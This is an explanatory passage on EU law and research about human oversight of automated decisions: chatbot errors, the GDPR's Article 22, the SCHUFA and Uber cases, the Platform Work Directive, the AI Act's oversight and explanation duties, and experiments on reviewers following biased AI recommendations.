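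Article 50 does not give anyone the right to speak to a person, but other laws do in some situations. Since 19 June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have let consumers ask for a human when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In December 2025, Spain passed a broader law that bans large companies and providers of basic services from relying on automated answers alone. It gave companies a year to adapt. A different right covers automated decisions with legal effects, such as refusing a loan.

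A right to reach a person does little for customers if that person can't put the chatbot's mistake right. Moffatt reached Air Canada's employees by phone and by email, and one of them admitted the chatbot's answer was misleading. A better rule would let front-line staff honour a chatbot's wrong answer up to a fixed sum. With a limit of $1,000, Air Canada's staff could have settled the matter in February 2023.

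### Answers to the five questions

1. Who can change the result? The company can change the chatbot's next answer quickly. Aesthetify switched its chatbot off as soon as the association complained. Undoing the harm from an earlier answer takes an employee with authority over refunds, or a court.
2. With what information? The customer sees the answer and perhaps a link. She should keep a screenshot, because she may otherwise be unable to prove what the answer was. An employee who takes over needs to see the same conversation.
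3. In how much time? Moffatt's flight left the day after the chat. Customers often ask when they are about to pay or travel, which leaves little time to compare pages or wait for a person.
4. Under what incentives? The company saves money on every chat and pays only for the errors that customers pursue. It would have more reason to look for errors itself if it had to contact everyone who had received the same wrong answer.
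5. With what remedy for the affected person? Moffatt won without a lawyer, but almost 15 months after applying for the refund. Many people would not spend that long on $650, so complaints by consumer associations may protect more customers than individual claims do.

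## Borrowers and drivers who contest an automated decision

Jake Moffatt could challenge Air Canada because he could see the chatbot's answer and save it. A borrower whose bank turns her down, or a driver whose app locks him out, usually sees only the result. They have to find out that software played a part in the decision before they can contest it.

The main EU law on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Its protection depends on whether a human took part in the decision, so courts have had to decide how much a human must do to count as taking part.

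### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision in only three situations:

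- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Even then, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Suppose an online lender's software refuses a nurse a loan because it treats her maternity pay as a permanent cut in salary. She can explain the payslips, ask for a different decision and have an employee look at her file. The lender can still refuse the loan. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Without that information, she might never learn that the payslips were the problem.

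Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal, the lender can argue that a human decided and that the article does not apply. The nurse does lose these rights if an employee really decides, even though that employee may misread the payslips just as the software did. The AI Act has a separate right to an explanation, which does not require the decision to be fully automated.

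### A credit score that counted as a decision

A woman called OQ in court papers applied for a loan in Germany. The lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely someone is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

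The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges there asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether Article 22 covered the score. The Court answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

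Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated, but it was less clear that a score sent to a bank was a "decision". The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court interpreted it broadly enough to include a calculation of a person's creditworthiness. The Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The Court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

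The judgment placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which has the information. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation. The bank might have owed her one but could not have given it, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The judgment still allows credit scores, but an agency needs one of the three exceptions if its clients rely on its scores in this way. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law provided one. It had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores, not their production.

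### How strongly a bank draws on a score

The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". It relied on how often a low score led to a refusal. That frequency does not show why staff agreed with the score, and neither does VioGén's 95% agreement rate.

In an invented example, two banks each refuse 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. Both then ask experienced staff to assess the same 100 files with the score hidden. Staff at the first bank still refuse 90 of the 95, but staff at the second refuse only 40. The score changed the outcome for 5 applicants at the first bank and 55 at the second. A bank that claims its employees make the decisions could run this test, and a court would learn much more from the results than from the employees' job descriptions.

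The judgment probably does not apply to every company that makes scoring software. SCHUFA calculated OQ's score itself, from data it held about her. The provider in the housing benefit example sells a program that the city office runs on its own files, so the office would normally owe the applicant an explanation.

### What counts as an explanation

In a later Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had not given her meaningful information about its method. It had told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", according to the judgment published by BAILII. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna decided that the firm had already done enough.

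The information the firm did give CK may have been wrong. It showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the profiling had found that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court that heard her next challenge worried that a right to an explanation would be useless if a company could supply a false one. Its expert wanted the firm to disclose the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check for consistency.

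The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person affected can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not make sense of it. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may help more.

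For example, a company could tell a customer that she scored 570, that she needed 600, and that she lost 50 points for having two addresses in one year. She can see that she would have passed with one address. If the second address belongs to someone else, she can ask for a correction. If it is hers, she can argue that moving house has little to do with paying a small phone bill.

The research Ji reviews on such explanations distinguishes changes that would alter the result from changes a person can realistically make. A customer who learns that she would have passed if she were ten years older cannot change her age, but she can use the explanation to challenge the decision because it shows that her age counted against her.

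The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This review gives customers some protection against false explanations, because the authority or court can look at material that customers may not be allowed to see. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law did.

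### Drivers locked out of the Uber app

Ride-hailing drivers use an app that assigns their work, influences their pay and can end their access to customers. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases about such apps. One concerned Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. In the other two, six Uber drivers and three drivers for its competitor Ola had asked for their personal data, according to TaxiPoint, a news site for the taxi trade.

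The court recognised the drivers' right to information about the logic of automated systems for matching drivers with passengers, detecting fraud and setting prices that change with demand, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*. Assigning even one ride can be treated as a significant decision because a driver's income consists of many rides, and a system that regularly sends the better ones to other people can affect him as much as a pay cut.

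In the deactivation case, Uber argued that humans had been involved. It said its specially trained safety teams had reviewed the drivers' accounts, as they did whenever its software detected possible fraud. Uber had told the drivers that its decision was final and that they could not get their accounts back, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

The judges found that this human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". As TaxiPoint reports, staff at an Uber office in Kraków made the decisions remotely and gave the drivers no chance to be heard. Uber also did not make clear what qualifications these employees had. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), by the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that the court expressly rejected the "human in the loop" defence.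 The court also did not let Uber use trade secrets to justify withholding information needed to explain the decisions.

The lack of a hearing does more to make a review symbolic than the reviewer's distance does, since someone in Kraków can read a file as well as someone in London. Suppose a platform has 10,000 drivers, of whom 100 commit fraud. Its software correctly flags 90 of those, but also flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 honest drivers. About two in three flagged drivers are then innocent. A reviewer who sees only the pattern that triggered the flag has little basis for telling the innocent from the guilty. The driver may be able to explain the pattern, perhaps because his phone was faulty or a road was closed.

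Uber had to give the drivers enough information to understand why they were dismissed, including the factors in the decision and, at an aggregate level, their weights. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not done so for two of them and owed penalties. The drivers' union, ADCU, put the penalties at €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

Metikoš (2023), a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, explains that the rulings did not settle whether the right to meaningful information covers all automated decisions or only those that fall under Article 22. Lawyers disagreed on this point. Under the narrower reading, a company that adds a competent human reviewer could also avoid the duty to explain its software.

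### How regulators define meaningful involvement

EU data protection authorities had already addressed token reviews in guidelines they revised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam court criticised Uber on similar grounds. The guidelines' test does not mention time, although even a competent employee cannot consider all the data in each file when reviewing 200 files a day.

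The UK has since put the idea into law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations on which cases qualify.

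The British regulator's more detailed guidance on AI, written before the Act, requires reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have real influence over the result, including the authority to go against the system. They must not routinely apply its recommendations. The team leader in the housing benefit office would probably fail this test if she signed every refusal after glancing at the score, but she might pass if she read the payslips and sometimes sent a case back.

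The Act clarifies the definition but also makes it easier for organisations to use automated decisions. They no longer need one of the three exceptions unless they rely on sensitive data, such as health records. Instead, they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. People's protection therefore depends more on whether they use these rights.

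The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of the situations in which organisations may make them. Organisations could also automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. A bank could then rely on the contract exception for loans its own staff could assess. The proposal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments adopt it.

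### Human oversight and human review on platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people who find work through apps more protection than Article 22 does. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU work this way, and they can lose their income overnight if an app deactivates their account. The directive's rules on individual decisions apply to any decision "taken or supported" by software, so a platform cannot avoid them by having a human make the final decision.

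Article 10, on human oversight, requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how their automated systems affect workers, and to involve the workers' representatives. Platforms must have enough staff for this, with the training and authority to override the software. These staff are protected from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which could have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps such as changing the system or switching it off. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.

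Article 11, on human review, lets an individual worker ask for an explanation and speak to a contact person who has the authority to deal with the matter. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

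Article 10 mainly requires what the Dagstuhl framework calls systemic oversight, while Article 11 gives a single worker a remedy. The two depend on each other. A reviewer who restores one driver's account does not help the other 197 honest drivers in the example above unless someone also examines the fraud detector.

Two weeks is much shorter than a lawsuit but still a long time to go without income. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A wrongful two-week suspension would therefore cost such a courier up to about €500, and few people on these wages have the savings to cover it.

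The directive also makes it easier for workers to claim employee status. If a platform directs and controls their work, the law presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Automated management is part of the evidence, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). But the rights to an explanation and a review do not depend on employee status, which matters because courts may not treat all drivers alike. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to classify all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026).

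### Which countries met the deadline

Each member state had to write the directive's goals into its own law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four countries missed the deadline. The table combines a summary of her report in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) with Human Rights Watch's figure for countries without a draft.

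| Position around the deadline | Countries |
|---|---|
| Met the deadline | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Already had laws giving platform workers an employment status | Cyprus, Malta |
| Had met parts of the directive | Bulgaria, Czechia, Sweden |
| Had published no draft by late November | Eight countries, including Germany |

About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. When Human Rights Watch counted in late November, it did not yet include Lithuania among those that had finished. A law passed on time may still be a bad one. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) warned governments against creating "empty rights on paper".

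Some of the overdue laws may weaken workers' position. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive to reduce protections in other industries, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The Czech ministry had not responded to the criticism when the article was published. Key provisions of the Czech draft should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026).

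The delay matters to drivers because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If an app closes a Berlin driver's account before Germany passes its law, the driver has to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing German law. The Commission can take late governments to court, and the fines can be large, but the money does not go to the workers. Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

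### People who never complain

Critics often object that all these rights help only people who know about them and have the energy to use them. Suppose a faulty credit score causes 10,000 wrongful refusals. If 30% of those borrowers find out that the score was decisive, 5% of these contest it and half of them succeed, then only 75 of the 10,000 get a new decision. Those 75 may not be the people who need it most. Ji notes that disadvantaged people often have fewer trusted guides and less familiarity with institutions, and suffer more when something goes wrong.

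Complaining is also slow and uncertain. OQ lodged her complaint in October 2018, more than five years before the EU court's judgment. CK had a final ruling in her favour in 2019 but was still trying to enforce it when her case reached the same court. The Uber drivers won their appeal but had to go back to court because the company had not complied.

Although Article 22 speaks of a right, the Court in the SCHUFA judgment interpreted it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A lender that makes automated decisions prohibited by the article is therefore breaking the law even if no customer objects, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint. Austria's regulator did something similar in March 2025, two weeks after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make its members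 aware of their obligations to people whose credit they score.

A single complaint can also help many other people. The EU court's interpretation binds national courts in similar cases, so CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract changed what companies throughout the EU have to explain. People also don't always have to bring a case alone. A union and a data rights organisation supported the Uber drivers, and a consumer association brought the case over Aesthetify's chatbot.

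These replies show that the law can protect people who never complain, but someone still has to enforce it. The regulator in Hesse turned OQ away, and a letter to a trade association does not establish whether its members changed anything. The Platform Work Directive is a better answer because it requires the platform to look for harm itself and to involve workers' representatives. A lender could voluntarily look for harm too, by checking a sample of its refusals and reopening every decision affected by any fault it finds. In the example, all 10,000 borrowers would then get a new decision instead of 75.

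### Answers to the five questions

1. Who can change the result? A bank can lend to someone with a low score, though the banks in the SCHUFA case almost never did. A credit agency can correct the data but cannot grant the loan. On a platform, the directive requires a contact person with real authority.
2. With what information? A bank employee who receives a score without reasons cannot tell whether it rests on a mistake. Uber's reviewers had the company's data but had not heard the drivers.
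3. In how much time? Neither Article 22 nor the UK Act sets a minimum time for a review. An organisation could record how long its reviewers spend on each case, which would help a court to recognise a symbolic one.
4. Under what incentives? A bank that lends to the wrong person loses the money, while a bank that refuses the right person loses only the profit and rarely hears about it. A platform that can easily replace a driver likewise has little to gain from listening to him.
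5. With what remedy for the affected person? A borrower can ask the lender whether it used a score and the agency how it calculated it, and can complain to a regulator without hiring a lawyer. A driver who wins may get his account back but not necessarily the income he lost in the meantime.

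## How the EU AI Act divides duties between makers, employers, overseers and affected people

A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her, and she can't contest an automated decision she doesn't know about. The European Union's AI Act gives the company that makes the software and the employer that uses it duties that apply before anyone contests a decision. It also gives the applicant a right to an explanation.

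Suppose a furniture retailer advertises for a bookkeeper and receives 400 applications. Software scores and ranks them, and a recruiter reads the first 40 and invites eight people to interviews. The software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The recruiter is both user and overseer, and the applicants are the affected people.

The Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. A provider can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as one that ranks applicants does.

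### What the software must allow the recruiter to do

Under Article 14, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of doing well or a better score than 70% of applicants;
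- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the software or tell the retailer what to set up. Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, is the only use for which the Act generally requires two people to confirm a result.

A ranking makes some errors much easier to override than others. Suppose 60 of the 400 applicants are suitable, and the software places 30 of them in the top 40 and the other 30 further down. The recruiter can reject the ten unsuitable people in the top 40, but he never opens the files of the 30 suitable people below, so his detection rate for those errors is zero, however well the override button works. If he also read 36 of the remaining 360 applications, chosen at random, he could expect to find three of the 30.

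### What the employer must do

Article 26 requires the retailer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The retailer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

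The article does not mention time. A retailer could train the recruiter well, give him full authority and then leave him 30 seconds for each application. A regulator might decide that "support" includes enough time, but the retailer cannot be sure of that from the text.

The recruiter also has little protection from a manager who dislikes overrides. The AI Act extends whistle-blower protection only to people who report infringements, whereas the Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal for doing their job. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) argues that workplaces penalise the person the Act relies on. It is an opinion piece with no data on how often this happens, but the Robodebt and Polish employment cases make the concern credible.

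An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This duty applies if the retailer's software also ranks employees for promotion. Under a separate paragraph, the retailer must tell outside applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Article 2(11) in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows member states and collective agreements to give workers more protection.

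### Who must assess the impact

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be affected, what harm could follow, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the market surveillance authority.

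The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that ranks job applicants must therefore make an assessment, but the furniture retailer does not have to. A private bank must make one for software that scores borrowers but generally not for software that ranks its job applicants.

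The retailer may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. A deployer that must also do a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act can now reuse parts of the data protection assessment. This saves work, but the deployer may copy a document about data without asking whether anyone can correct a wrong ranking.

### What the applicant can ask

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took a real part, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR.

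Suppose a retailer's software ranked an applicant 250th because she had spent two years out of work caring for her mother. She would learn from a useful explanation that the recruiter read only the first 40 files and that the gap in her employment lowered her score. An explanation such as "We considered your application carefully with the help of software" would be almost useless to her. Even after giving a good explanation, the retailer would not have to reconsider her, because Article 86 contains no right to a new decision.

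### Later deadlines and a weaker training duty

Most of these duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk rules. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have started to apply. The AI Omnibus is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR.

| Duty or right | Who is responsible | Applies from |
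|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Provider and employer | 2 February 2025, weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Competent overseers, information for workers and applicants (Article 26) | Employer | 2 December 2027 |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Public employers and some others | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Employer | 2 August 2026 on paper |

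The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The transparency duties in Article 50 already apply if the retailer interviews applicants with a chatbot, whether or not the system is high-risk (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect in practice. The Omnibus did not postpone the article, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and the right covers only those systems. A court would have to decide whether an applicant can already use the right. The employer's duty to tell applicants about the software starts only in December 2027, so until then an applicant may have a right to an explanation of a tool that the Act does not require anyone to mention to her.

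If a provider lawfully sold a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same model, so a retailer that buys an unchanged tool in 2029 might have none of the duties in Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Hiring software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most products, but it gives providers a reason to sell early and avoid major redesigns.

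The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly small ones.

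The difference is modest, since the old duty already required only a best effort. A company that offers a short online course can now more easily argue that it has done enough, even if its staff learned nothing. From December 2027, the recruiter will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires, because he oversees a high-risk system. His colleagues who use AI for ordinary office work will have only the weaker protection of Article 4.

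### Standards and guidance on effective oversight

The Act leaves many details to technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume it meets the legal requirement the standard covers. The Omnibus cites the late arrival of these standards as one reason for the delay.

Johann Laux, who leads a research project on the law of oversight, said in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that the International Organization for Standardization was writing a standard on human oversight but was not close to finishing it. The delay was still only a proposal at the time. He also warned against standards that amount to checklists. A company could give an overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then tick a box to record that it had instructed her. To know whether the instructions worked, it would have to test what she did with them. Laux acknowledged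 that such tests are slow and expensive.

The Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties in Article 50, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, still described them as a draft that spring. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26 but sets no date. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

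### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

A Joint Research Centre experiment tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

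The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do best. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score, while a "generic" version also used gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. For hiring, the generic model was 91.3% accurate and the fair one 84.5%, but the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of people. An employer who cared only about predicted performance would therefore have had a reason to choose the discriminatory model.

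In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 the generic one. Their pay depended partly on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

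Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time.

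People can ignore much of an AI's advice and still be led into discrimination by it, because frequent overrides don't necessarily correct its bias. To remove the bias, the professionals had to override the AI when gender or nationality had tipped the result, and follow it otherwise. If they had instead rejected 45% of all recommendations at random, their detection rate and false override rate would both have been 45%. Random overrides reduce errors only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

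The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices, so their overrides were not entirely random. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. The warning resembled the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires, but it was not enough to prevent discrimination.

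### What the professionals said about their employers

After the experiment, 13 volunteers from it took part in interviews and group sessions. They distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. If the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first.

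They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. These requests are reasonable. A recruiter who never hears what became of the people he rejected cannot learn which of his overrides were mistakes.

Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common such loyalty is among recruiters. The larger experiment was artificial because participants saw only a few characteristics of each applicant, the job was adding up numbers, and participants earned about €4 to €6. Real recruiters can read CVs and talk to applicants, and they have more to lose from a bad decision. But they also have managers and targets, which the experiment left out.

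### A newer experiment with biased CV screening

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. Without AI recommendations, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI was biased, they favoured the same group as the AI in up to 90% of cases.

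The two experiments differed in ways that could explain the gap. The Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals who had received an explicit warning, and they saw a grade for each characteristic. In the American study, applicants of different races were equally qualified, so a participant could follow the AI without choosing a less qualified one. Reviewers did not reliably remove the bias in either experiment.

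The American team also tried a remedy by having some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links groups of people with ideas such as high status. Afterwards, choices that went against common stereotypes about race and status rose by 13%. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether the effect would last through a recruiter's working week.

### Green's argument against relying on overseers

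Before the Act became law, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, criticised oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they relied on abilities people mostly lack. Wilson and colleagues quote him calling this reliance "an uninterrogated assumption".

Green also thinks that such policies can do harm. Suppose a public office could not defend letting a flawed algorithm make decisions alone. Adding an employee who can override the algorithm makes it look acceptable. If she fails to catch its errors, people still suffer the consequences, and the office can blame her. Without the promise of oversight, the office might never have bought the algorithm.

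He therefore thinks that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency should need democratic approval before going ahead.

If the same standard applied to the furniture retailer, it would have to show that its recruiters notice when the software ranks people wrongly. The two experiments suggest it might struggle to do so. If it couldn't, it would have to change the process or do without the ranking.

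### How well the replies work

Defenders of the Act can answer that it does not rely on the overseer alone. Under Article 14, oversight deals in particular with risks that remain despite the other requirements. The provider must also manage risks, examine its data for possible bias, and make the system suitably accurate. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports dividing the duties this way, because removing gender from the model reduced gender bias, while a warning did not prevent it. Banks concludes that review by professionals alone has repeatedly failed to prevent bias, so the system's design and governance must change too.

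This is a good answer to the charge that oversight is the only safeguard, but it does not meet Green's demand for proof. Providers of hiring tools generally assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. Article 27 comes closest to his proposal because it requires public bodies to plan their oversight in advance. But they only have to describe the oversight, not test it, and they notify an authority without needing its approval.

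Others stress what human judgment adds. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness alongside non-discrimination. An applicant with a gap in her career may need someone who can understand the reason for it. That supports letting a recruiter talk to her before deciding, but it does little to justify having a recruiter who only approves a list.

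Another reply is that how well people work with AI depends on how the work is arranged. MASAI's radiologists worked well with AI, even though other radiologists followed wrong suggestions in the laboratory. Green's evidence therefore cannot show that oversight will fail everywhere. But it does strengthen his case for testing, because a hospital or employer cannot know in advance which result it will get. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators some basis for asking providers for such tests, and the missing standards could make this explicit.

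His demand for democratic approval is harder to apply to private companies. A retailer cannot hold a public consultation whenever it buys hiring software, but it could publish its test results or show them to the works council. Applicants would have less say, although companies can consult them too. According to WIDE+'s *Online Roundtable Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025), the FINDHR project on discrimination in hiring gathered the views of 167 people at increased risk of discrimination in seven European countries.

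### Who takes the blame

The Act formally places responsibility on organisations. The duties in Article 26 belong to the retailer, not the recruiter, and fines for breaking most such duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. This partly answers Green, because a company cannot avoid a fine simply by naming an employee as overseer.

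Inside the company, blame can still fall on the employee. Suppose a journalist discovers that the retailer interviewed seven men and one woman, and the retailer replies that a trained recruiter approved every invitation. That would be true, but the recruiter saw only the 40 applications that the software ranked highest. He could not tell from one list whether the software tended to rank men above women, but the retailer or the provider could have checked by comparing rankings across hundreds of vacancies.

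After two Boeing crashes, people blamed the pilots until investigators found that an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the plane down. Laux uses this example to show how front-line workers who oversee AI could also be blamed for its failures. He adds that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human cannot do the job, the promise of oversight misleads the public and exposes the employee to blame.

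The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which dealt with compensation, could have made the problem worse. Wilson and colleagues argue that it gave companies a reason to claim that a human was in the loop, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so an applicant who wants compensation for discrimination has to rely mainly on existing equality and data protection law.

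An employer can judge its overseers more fairly by asking whether a competent person could have caught the error with the same information and time. If not, whoever designed the process is at fault. If the overseer could have caught it but did not look, it is reasonable to hold them responsible.

### Answers to the five questions

1. Who can change the result? The recruiter can invite anyone, whatever the ranking. An applicant in 250th place benefits from this only if he opens her file.
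2. With what information? The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks. The recruiter also has each applicant's CV, but he needs figures from the retailer or the provider to see whether the rankings disadvantage a group.
3. In how much time? At two minutes each, 400 applications take more than 13 hours to read, and 40 take 80 minutes. The retailer bought the software to save this time, so it is unlikely to give much of it back for checking unless someone requires it.
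4. Under what incentives? A recruiter gets credit for filling a vacancy quickly. Nobody notices the good bookkeeper he never met, and the professionals in the interviews were reluctant to challenge company guidelines.
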